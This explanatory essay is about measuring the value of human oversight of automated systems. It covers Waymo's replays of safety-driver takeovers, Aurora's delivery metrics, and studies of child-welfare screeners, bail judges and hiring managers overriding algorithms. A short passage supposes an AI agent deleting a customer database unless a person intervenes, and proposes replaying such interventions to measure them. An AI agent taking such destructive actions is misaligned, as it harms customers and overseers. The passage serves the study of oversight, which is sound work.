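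| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag opens in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Measuring what the drivers contributed requires two adjustments to these totals. Two of the 29 simulated contacts did happen, but the takeover made them milder, and Waymo listed them under the worse outcome its replay predicted. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Cars with safety drivers therefore had 19 real contacts. By Waymo's estimate, they would have had 46 without the takeovers, so the drivers prevented 27, or 59%.

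Takeovers made an even larger difference to the more serious contacts. Of the eight that involved an airbag, five were simulated, and one of the other three happened without a driver on board. So without takeovers, the cars would have had seven such contacts in the miles with drivers, and takeovers prevented or at least softened five of them.

Schwall and colleagues also say that the replays found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If that percentage refers to the same driving, 29 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, and there must have been over 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Fewer than one in a thousand affected whether the car hit something or how hard. Yet those few prevented more than half of all the contacts and most of the serious ones. (Most of the others were not failed attempts to prevent a collision. Waymo says that only a tiny fraction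 of disengagements had anything to do with safety.)

The drivers' overall catch rate was 59%, but they were much better at preventing some kinds of collision than others. Of 15 collisions in which vehicles met at an angle, usually because one turned or crossed in front of the other, 14 happened only in simulation. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 really happened. A safety driver can brake or steer away when someone pulls out of a side street, but she can do little about a driver who runs into the back of her car at a red light.

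The safety driver was also seldom correcting a serious mistake by the software. In all eight airbag cases, someone else had broken a traffic rule. In one, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The software would have braked from 44 to 31 mph and still hit it, and the safety driver did better. None of the 47 contacts involved the car leaving the road or hitting a fixed object.

If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the cars averaged 25 mph, the 6.1 million miles would have taken 244,000 hours and cost roughly $7.3 million, or about $270,000 for each contact prevented. That is far more than the damage from a typical contact on this list, since more than half of the simulated ones were too mild to injure anyone. On these figures alone, the drivers would probably not have been worth their wages. To justify the expense, the company would have to have learned enough from studying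 takeovers, or the drivers would have to have provided protection against much worse crashes.

The data contain no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without one is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 2 million miles, about 45 times the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Replaying takeovers shows what would have happened without them, but it doesn't add miles to the record. Schwall and colleagues suggest that the geometry of milder collisions may help in assessing the risk of more serious ones. The worst collision on their list, in which an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo's path, was close to the next grade of severity.

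The 59% also applies only to a particular kind of reviewer. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, banned them from using phones and monitored them for drowsiness. A bored owner supervising the same software might have added less.

### Where the predictions could be wrong

All 27 prevented contacts are predictions, so any bias in the simulator also biases the estimate of what the drivers added. The main finding would still hold with fairly large errors. If a third of the predicted contacts would not have happened, the drivers prevented 18 of 37 contacts, or 49%. If the replays showed only half of the contacts that would have happened, the drivers prevented 54 of 73, or 74%.

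One source of error is that the published results give each road user a single predicted reaction. Suppose a driver behind the car has to brake within 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting it. If the modeled driver brakes after 1.2 seconds, the replay predicts no contact. But if one real driver in ten would have taken longer than 1.5 seconds, the takeover prevented a tenth of a contact on average. Two hundred takeovers like this among the 29,000 would add 20 contacts to the 27. Some of these missed contacts would be severe, because a driver looking at his phone may not brake at all.

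A replay can also overstate what a takeover prevented. In one of the five simulated airbag cases, a vehicle was driving towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road late at night. The simulated car stopped in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have kept to his actual path. If he would have swerved instead, the takeover did not prevent a crash.

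Simulating a range of possible reactions would give each takeover a probability of contact instead of a yes or no. Waymo could have done this, since it says it uses both kinds of model and its 2016 report describes a simulator that can create thousands of variations of one takeover. Schwall and colleagues chose single reactions because these are simpler and more transparent.

The replays are also short, because after a few seconds other people's behaviour becomes hard to model and the simulated car may have reached places that the real car's sensors never recorded. Schwall and colleagues do not model second impacts, such as when a car bounces into another lane after the first collision. They estimate that the first impact is at least as severe as any later one in 99% of collisions between vehicles in areas like theirs, but in only 95% of fatal ones. Leaving out second impacts therefore hardly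 affects the total but matters more for deaths.

Nobody outside Waymo has checked these predictions against the company's own models, which are proprietary. Schwall and colleagues invite other researchers to review the 47 events. A reviewer would also need a random sample of the replays that showed no contact, because any contacts the simulator missed would be among them. Waymo compares its simulator with real cars on closed tracks, for example in hard braking, but this tests its model of the car, not of other drivers. If the company's interests affect the results, they probably make Waymo's own drivers look less useful than they were, since each simulated contact counts against its software.

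A more direct test is to remove the driver and count the contacts. At the rate predicted from the replays, the 65,000 driverless miles in the Phoenix data should have produced about 0.5 contacts. They produced one, which is consistent with that rate but also with many others.

Waymo later reported 20 contacts in its first million driverless miles, compared with about 7.5 expected at the Phoenix rate. None caused a reported injury, and none was related to an intersection. This comparison is not a fair test of the replays, because the driverless cars used later software and may have driven on different kinds of road. It suggests that the replays predicted too few minor contacts and perhaps too many collisions at intersections, but at the Phoenix rate, a million miles would contain no angled collision about 9% of the time by chance.

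### How others have used replay since

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has used simulation to decide which interventions to leave out of its results. It reports the share of loads its trucks delivered without on-site help. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025), miles on which a truck received help count as unaided if internal analysis, including simulation, finds that the truck did not need the help. The share was 79% for that quarter, or 88% excluding two weeks in which the software had a fault.

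Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 95% for loads that used the launch version of the software and 88% for all versions. The company had expected to reach about 90% by launch. Its trucks began regular driverless runs on 27 April 2025.

Excusing unnecessary help is reasonable when the purpose is to predict how a truck will manage alone, but Aurora does not say how many loads it excused. If 70 loads in 100 received no help, excusing 25 of the other 30 gives a result of 95%, while excusing only ten gives 80%. Publishing both the number of interventions and the number excused would show how much the result depends on the company's judgement. The measure also counts help with a flat tyre, so it does not show the share of trips on which the driving software needed a person.

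Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve the software. They describe a problem with any replay. Road users who follow their recorded paths cannot react when the car does something different. Simulated ones can, but they may not repeat the behaviour that made the safety driver take over. For example, if a cyclist dashing across the road caused the takeover, the simulated cyclist might wait at the kerb, and the replay would show nothing wrong.

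Zhou and colleagues also found that retraining the software from the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because its mistake had usually begun earlier. An engineer fixing the mistake therefore has to go back to where it started, but a measurement of what the safety driver added should begin at the takeover, because she had changed nothing before then.

Their method also tries to identify casual takeovers, for which the software needs no correction. It looks for behaviour by nearby road users that the software has rarely met, and treats the takeover as casual if it finds none. In one simulated test, a driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the software hadn't noticed. The method found no fault in the driving policy in 568 of 600 cases. This was intended, because the fault lay in the software's perception and retraining the policy would not help. But stopping may still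 have prevented a collision, so using the same filter to judge safety drivers would discard some of their most useful takeovers.

### Rerunning other kinds of decision

A replay predicts what the machine would have done next and what would have happened as a result. For a car, engineers predict the machine's actions by running the software again, and the result from physics and a few seconds of human reactions. In a bail case, the machine's recommendation is already on file, so only the result needs predicting. But running the software again can't show whether a detained defendant would have come to court months later.

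AI agents that work on a computer are closer to the car. When a person stops an agent, engineers could restore a copy of its files and conversation from that moment and let the copy continue where it can do no damage. An agent may act differently each time, so they would repeat this, perhaps 100 times. If the agent deletes a customer database in seven of the runs, there is about a 7% chance that the intervention prevented a deletion. If it deletes the database in none of them, the chance could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

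Replaying would work best for programming tasks in which the copy contains everything the agent needs and automatic tests can check the result. OpenAI's researchers, who step in during more than half of the successful long tasks, could use it to find out how many of those tasks would have succeeded without intervention, and they would not have to leave any real work uncorrected. They would need to save the exact version of the model, its instructions and the state of every tool it was using.

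Replaying becomes harder when the agent deals with the outside world. If the copy sends an email, someone or something has to reply. Recorded replies fit only the messages the agent actually sent, and invented ones may be unrealistic, which is the same difficulty Zhou and colleagues describe for traffic. The errors also build up. Suppose each invented reply is realistic 95% of the time and one unrealistic reply is enough to send the run off course. Four replies in a row will all be realistic 81% of the time, but fifty in a row only 8%.

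Over a long task, the result also depends on whether the replay removes one of the reviewer's interventions or all of them. Suppose a person corrects an agent three times, and any one of the corrections would have been enough to save the task. Removing only one changes nothing, so three separate replays would suggest that she added no value, even though the task fails when all three are removed. Waymo's replays avoid most of this problem because each covers only a few seconds, and another takeover seldom follows so soon.

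Other safeguards also have more time to work. Nobody else can brake for a safety driver in the second before a collision, but over a week a colleague, an automatic check or an angry customer might notice an agent's mistake. A replay that leaves out these safeguards overstates what the reviewer added, and including them requires predicting what they would have done. Rerunning the agent from AISI's test could show what it would have done if the maintainer had approved its code, but not how soon somebody would have reported the problem.

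Engineers could instead stop the replay at the first action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or publishing code. They would then know how often the intervention prevented that action, and could use similar cases where the action was taken to estimate the harm separately.

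## Natural experiments on human overrides

Researchers can't rerun a defendant's months on bail in a simulator, so for decisions about people they sometimes find a comparison in a natural experiment, an event outside their control that causes similar cases to be treated differently. A software fault might show staff wrong advice about some cases but leave enough data for researchers to work out the right advice later. Or a court might give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so that similar defendants come before strict and lenient judges.

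### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a program that showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The program used county records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal histories, to predict whether the county would remove a child from the home and whether it would receive another call about the child. If the removal score was 18 or more, the program flagged the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

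The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for families with a history, so staff had seen some wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw up to December 2017 with scores later recalculated from the records.

If staff had followed the program blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether the score was right or wrong. They did not:

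| Calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Score was right or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose to investigate | almost 60% | about 30% |
| County opened a case after investigating | more than half | 15% |

Staff also investigated a smaller share of the calls that the program flagged by mistake (57%) than of all the calls it flagged (66%).

Staff had paid some attention to the program. After the county introduced it, they still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct removal score was 18 or more. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff could use the scores without depending on them. Staff had heard the call, which the program did not use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's data system, where it was still correct, and they had learned to do the job before the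 program existed.

Green counted this case as an exception to the generally poor record of human overrides. It is good evidence that reviewers with their own source of information can protect against a fault in the software. However, the fault was unusually easy to catch because staff could see the correct history on another screen. When all the inputs are right and the prediction is still wrong, staff have no such record to check it against.

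### A closer look at the fault

The fault did not affect scores at random. In a longer paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data, controlling for the month, the type of allegation and the member of staff. They could partly predict whether a family's score would be wrong from its other data. Among calls with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low. A low score should not make staff more worried, so these calls were probably more serious in ways that the correct score did not capture. Some of the gap between 60% and 30% may therefore reflect how serious the calls were rather than how well staff corrected the scores.

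The evidence on mistaken flags is also limited, because Fogliato and colleagues found only 41. The 95% range around a rate of 57% is therefore wide, from about 42% to 72%, and includes the 66% for all flagged calls. In the reanalysis, staff even seemed more likely to investigate a call with a mistaken flag than a similar call without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to a case. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but both are what one would expect if needing a supervisor's approval discouraged staff from overriding the flag.

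### Cases opened and harm prevented

Neither paper measures whether the overrides prevented harm to children. The closest measure is whether the county opened a case after a social worker visited the family. A social worker may open a case partly because the family has a long history with the county, and that history also raises the recalculated score. A match between the staff member's decision, the recalculated score and the social worker's decision may therefore not show that the child was in danger, or that the county's services made the child safer.

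Nobody investigated the calls that staff turned down, so the study can't show how many children came to harm after staff wrongly overrode a high score. The county also had a limited number of investigators, so if staff investigated an extra family because they distrusted a low score, they probably had to turn down another call. The value of the override depends on both decisions.

The "correct" score in this study is the one the program would have shown if it had worked properly. Staff who departed from a wrong score often moved closer to that score, so the study shows that they could compensate for a malfunctioning program, but not that they improved on a working one.

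Fogliato and colleagues make one comparison with the program working alone. Staff investigated 62% of calls about Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of nine percentage points. If the county had investigated the same number of calls by taking the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. This difference affects who faces an investigation, but it doesn't show which set of decisions protected more children.

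### Comparing judges with the algorithm that advises them

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) estimates what a properly working tool would have achieved without its reviewers, the bail judges of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

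The algorithm gave each defendant a risk score based on age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for those with the highest risk of a new arrest, about 16% of the total. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that also described the charges in detail and might mention that the defendant was homeless or mentally ill. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. For every 100 defendants, that works out roughly as follows:

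| | Algorithm recommends release | Algorithm recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 74 | 9 |
| Judge detains | 10 | 7 |

The judges released 83% of defendants, and the algorithm would have released 84%. The overrides therefore mostly changed which defendants went to jail rather than how many, so the value of the judges' discretion depends on whether they chose better than the algorithm.

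Angelova and colleagues measure the quality of judges' decisions by pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct even if she ranks defendants by risk just as well. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If 16% of the people she releases commit misconduct and 14% of the algorithm's choices would have, her misconduct rate is two percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

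The algorithm's 80% includes some people whom the judge detained, so the selective labels problem returns, but other judges' decisions help to solve it. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on when the police arrest him. Among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge should see a similar mix of defendants.

If the algorithm released 80% of defendants, it would release those with the lowest scores. If one judge released all such defendants who came before her, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges detained. If no judge did, the researchers can extrapolate from the judges' release rates. For example, if judges who release 80% of this group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, a straight line through those points reaches 14% at 100%.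 The researchers use that as their estimate of the misconduct rate under the algorithm. They repeat the calculation for other score cutoffs, to cover release rates from about 70% to 100%.

Without near-random assignment, Angelova and colleagues would have had to assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

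### Ninety per cent did worse

The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's decisions would have at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance, meaning that they would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people by lottery.

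Judging by the standard errors, the 95% range for the increase in misconduct is about 1.4 to 3.4 points, so the judges as a group are very unlikely to have improved on the algorithm. At least three-quarters of them probably did worse than the algorithm. The share who did no better than chance is less certain, with a range of about 42% to 97%.

These numbers come closer to measuring the judges' marginal contribution than anything in an override log. Angelova and colleagues calculate that letting the algorithm decide at the judges' release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, a benefit to society of about $2.8 million. By that measure, the judges' discretion had negative value even before counting their time.

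The choice of how many people to detain may matter much more. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but the researchers estimate that it would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, and the researchers put the gain in earnings and government benefits at $58 million. (The lower rate would not mean fewer offences. Misconduct by 15.9% of 83 people is about 13 cases, while 14.7% of 100 is about 15.)

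### Skilled judges overrode just as often

To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into two groups. The defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower under the more skilled group than it would have been under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the less skilled group. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal records.

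An override log from this court would therefore not have shown which judges added value, even if it had included all the data the algorithm had on each defendant. If the court had tried to improve decisions by disciplining the judges who overrode the algorithm most often, it would have punished both skilled and unskilled judges.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's data alone. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct. The skilled judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the unskilled judges' were worse. Using other information about defendants therefore improved the skilled judges' decisions but made the unskilled judges' decisions worse.

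Unskilled judges were more likely than skilled ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither factor predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people when the reports judges read listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the unskilled ones put more weight on race, and the skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

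Unskilled judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while skilled judges' rate hardly changed. The alarming case gave almost no information about the defendants who followed, and the drop in releases had no detectable effect on misconduct.

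The skilled judges were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to set money bail. If treatment makes people more likely to return to court, part of these judges' advantage comes from helping the people they release rather than from choosing better whom to release. A county could get some of that benefit by offering treatment to everyone the algorithm would release.

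Years of experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but this was the only clear relationship among several personal characteristics, and with so many comparisons one may appear by chance. The data are too noisy to tell reliably which individual judges are skilled. The researchers called a judge skilled unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so the skilled group must include some judges who were no better than it. The differences in skill still seem real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

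### Extending the line across judges

The estimates assume that the line fitted to the judges' results continues beyond the data, and small errors in that extrapolation can reverse the conclusion. If the misconduct rate was 15.9% among the 83% of people who were released, and would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released, it would have been about 9% among the people judges detained. Judges would then have been detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the detained group's rate would have been about 21%, and judges would have been detaining riskier people than they released.

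This mainly affects the comparison with chance, which uses the estimate for all defendants. The comparison with the algorithm is more secure, because there was usually at least one judge who released all the defendants with low scores, so the line hardly needs extending. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge in each group and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line made little difference.

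The method assumes that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, which the researchers checked using the characteristics in their data. Unlike some similar methods, it does not assume that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct. But if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risk, the low misconduct rates among defendants they released would pull the line down and make the algorithm look better than it was. Angelova and colleagues found skilled judges at all release rates, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

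### Whether misconduct is all that counts

A judge might accept more missed court dates in return for fewer violent crimes. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate them on that basis.

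The cost weights are less informative about the most severe crimes. Angelova and colleagues used the lowest available estimate within each category, so a violent offence counts as an assault, not a murder. This avoids exaggerating the cost of human discretion, but it also means a judge who prevented a killing would get no more credit than one who prevented an assault. It would also be impossible to identify such a judge from the data, because each judge released only about 500 people on average. By the rule of three, 500 releases without a killing would be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 170.

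The study is therefore evidence against the idea that these judges made up for many poor overrides by preventing violent crime in general. It can't rule out that some of them prevented a few exceptionally serious crimes. But anyone claiming this would have to explain why judges who are worse than the algorithm at predicting violent arrests would be better at predicting arrests for the most serious violent crimes.

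Fixing the release rate also treats every detention as equally harmful. Detaining a parent who lives alone with two children does more harm than detaining someone with no job or dependants, and a judge might release the parent despite a slightly higher risk. Local law doesn't allow judges to consider this, but a full account of gains and losses would include it. To look for such motives, the researchers analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. They had no direct measure of how much harm each detention caused.

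The results come from one city with an algorithm built on local data, and a randomised bail trial in Wisconsin had a different result. How judges compare also depends on the quality of the algorithm. The share who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a more sophisticated model, and more of the same judges would have looked skilled if the algorithm had been poorer.

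### When a recommendation changes the decision

Comparing human decisions with those of an algorithm acting alone does not show how people respond to the algorithm's advice. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) describes reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that gave judges risk assessments. The assessments recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration hardly changed, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice.

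Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger effect in Kentucky by looking at a narrower decision. Judges there could already see whether each defendant was predicted to be at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for those at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, so a change in judges' decisions could show the effect of the recommendation itself.

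Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%. But the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored before. To separate the two effects, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in decisions at that boundary suggested judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the high-risk cutoff.

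These figures do not necessarily conflict with the small effect on incarceration. A judge who drops money bail for someone who would have paid it makes a more lenient decision without keeping anyone out of jail.

Albright attributes the rise in lenient decisions to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives judges. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but if she followed the advice, whoever designed the system shares the blame. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have treated the recommendation as an instruction, or found it easier to accept a suggested answer than to justify another. The rise in lenient decisions also doesn't show that the decisions improved.

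A reviewer's agreement with an algorithm is weaker evidence of her opinion than it appears. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is dangerous but releases him because the algorithm recommends it and she will not be blamed for following it. The log records agreement, although she noticed a possible error and left it uncorrected. Her catch rate depends on the consequences of disagreeing as well as on her skill, so a court could change it by changing those consequences, without retraining her or altering the algorithm's predictions.

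### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Among the bail judges, the override rate was unrelated to skill. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a different pattern at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The firms gave applicants a computerised test that rated them green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. A manager made an exception by hiring an applicant over someone with a higher rating.

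Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test results. This mattered to the firms because half the workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. At the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions led to higher productivity, so it does not appear that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they knew something useful about the applicant.

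Nobody assigned applicants to managers at random, so the evidence is weaker than in the bail study. The firms' data also left out job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The green applicants in a given month might also have been weaker than their ratings suggested. Good managers would then make more exceptions and still end up with poor hires. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems by comparing similar groups of applicants, but could not eliminate them.

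Even if the pattern is causal, firms should not necessarily ban exceptions. Suppose one manager makes five exceptions a year, all good, and another makes five good ones and 20 bad ones. The second manager makes more exceptions and has worse hires on average, but a ban would also prevent the two managers' ten good exceptions. A limit on the number of exceptions might work better, if managers know which of theirs are good.

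The comparison between managers shows what tends to accompany frequent exceptions, but not what would happen if a firm stopped managers from overruling the test. A firm could find out by requiring a randomly chosen group of managers to follow the test and comparing their hires with those of managers who could still overrule it.

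## Randomised trials of people, algorithms and the two together

If a firm makes some managers follow its hiring test and lets others overrule it, the firm is comparing the test alone with the test plus a human reviewer. A complete trial would add a third group of managers who decide without the test. If the firm assigns cases to the groups at random, the groups should be alike at the start, and a large difference in results must come from how each group made its decisions.

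### Three groups

Suppose a court assigns 3,000 defendants at random in this way, and each group detains the same number of people:

| Who decides | New offences per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 150 |
| Algorithm alone | 130 |
| Judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 125 |

A judge using the algorithm prevents 25 more offences per 1,000 defendants than a judge alone, and five more than the algorithm alone. Without the middle row, which shows the results for the algorithm alone, the court would know that the algorithm helps the judge but not whether the judge improves on the algorithm.

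The court also avoids the selective labels problem, because it only has to count the offences in each group and doesn't need to know whether a particular detention was a mistake.

Researchers can seldom include the algorithm-alone group. The law usually requires a judge to make the bail decision, and many American states require a doctor to review a medical denial. The group also raises an ethical problem, because if reviewers do catch severe errors, removing them from a third of the cases will hurt somebody, and researchers can't rule this out before running the trial. They can run the algorithm alone where its errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, or in a laboratory on old cases with known answers, but neither setting is much like a bail hearing.

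### A bail trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way around the missing group in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to demand cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local considerations into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

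The researchers showed this recommendation to the judge in a random half of cases. They computed it in the other half too, but kept it hidden. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
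| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when she could not see it and in 24.5% when she could. An ordinary override log contains only the lower figure, so it understates how often the reviewer would have disagreed without seeing the recommendation. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is also a net change. Seeing the recommendation may have changed her decision to match it in 8% of cases and to differ from it in another 2.4%.

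The judge agreed with the recommendation about 75% of the time when she could see it, but she would have agreed about 70% of the time without seeing it, so most of that agreement is not evidence of deference. An employer can estimate how much of a reviewer's agreement is her own opinion by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases.

Seeing the recommendation hardly affected how many people had to pay. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

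### Measuring a change in errors that nobody can count

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The first error is visible in the records. The second is hidden by the selective labels problem, because the records don't show how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

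The trial can still measure how much the recommendation changed the total. Suppose the results for new crimes were these:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Showing the recommendation reduced errors of leniency by ten. To measure the change in needless cash bail, the researchers rely on random assignment, which gives both groups about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 760 such people. With the recommendation hidden, the judge gave signature bonds to 600 of them and demanded needless cash bail from 160. With it shown, she demanded it from 150. If the true number is 800, the needless demands come to 200 and 190. The difference is ten whatever the true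 number is, so the recommendation prevented 20 errors of both kinds combined per 1,000 defendants, although the number of remaining errors is unknown.

The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about his score and this changed his behaviour. Judges in Dane County can also order drug tests or monitoring, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led a judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, and the monitoring kept the defendant out of trouble, the method would count this as a better choice of whom to release.

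### Limits on the recommendation alone

The algorithm never decided a case in Dane County by itself, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. Where it agreed with the judge, the two were right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagreed.

In 195 of the 943 cases with a hidden recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show how the person behaved. About 5% of the cases in the data led to a new violent crime. At that rate, the algorithm would have been right about ten of the 195 and wrong about 185, or about 175 more errors than the judge.

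In another 89 cases the judge demanded cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. If none of them would have committed a violent crime, the algorithm was right about all 89, and its disadvantage shrinks to 86 errors. If all of them would have, it grows to 264. The algorithm's error rate is therefore between 9 and 28 percentage points higher than the judge's, and no assumption about the 89 can put it ahead. (This ignores chance, and the 5% is only an average, so the limits are rough.)

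D'Amour shows that when only one group of cases is available, the distance between the limits is twice the share of cases in which the judge was harsher than the algorithm. That share is 9.4% here, so the limits are about 19 percentage points apart.

Using both groups brings the limits closer together. Suppose the algorithm recommends signature bonds for 640 of every 1,000 people. With the recommendation hidden, the judge gives signature bonds to 540 of them, of whom 90 commit a crime and 450 don't. With it shown, she gives them to 570, of whom 80 commit a crime and 490 don't. Since random assignment made the groups alike, at least 90 of the 640 would commit a crime if all of them got signature bonds, and at least 490 would not. The outcomes of the other 60 are unknown, compared with 100 or 70 using either group alone.

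### The recommendation was too harsh

Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change her error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, and did not clearly make her better at choosing when to override it.

The recommendation alone did worse than the judge who had not seen it, mainly because it would have led to more needless cash bail, whichever kind of misconduct the researchers looked at. They found much the same when they compared it with the judge who had seen it, which is the comparison that measures what the judge adds.

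The result for total errors is firm only for violent crime. The preprint's introduction also reports a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates, but its later analysis doesn't support this. In that analysis, the judge is clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, whereas an error rate counts the two equally.

For violent crime, the judge does better than the algorithm's recommendation as long as a violent crime by someone on a signature bond is no more than about 2.9 times as bad as a needless cash bail. Many people would say it is more than three times as bad. The evidence for the judge weakens as violent crime is given more weight, and if a violent crime is ten times as bad, the data don't show which does better. The algorithm was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

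They also gave a large language model, Llama 3, the same facts about each person and asked it for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model and received none of the other information available at a hearing, so this is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole file.

Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation only in selected cases would have helped very little. For new crimes, the best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the recommendation only when a person had fairly high scores and a warning for violence. This rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

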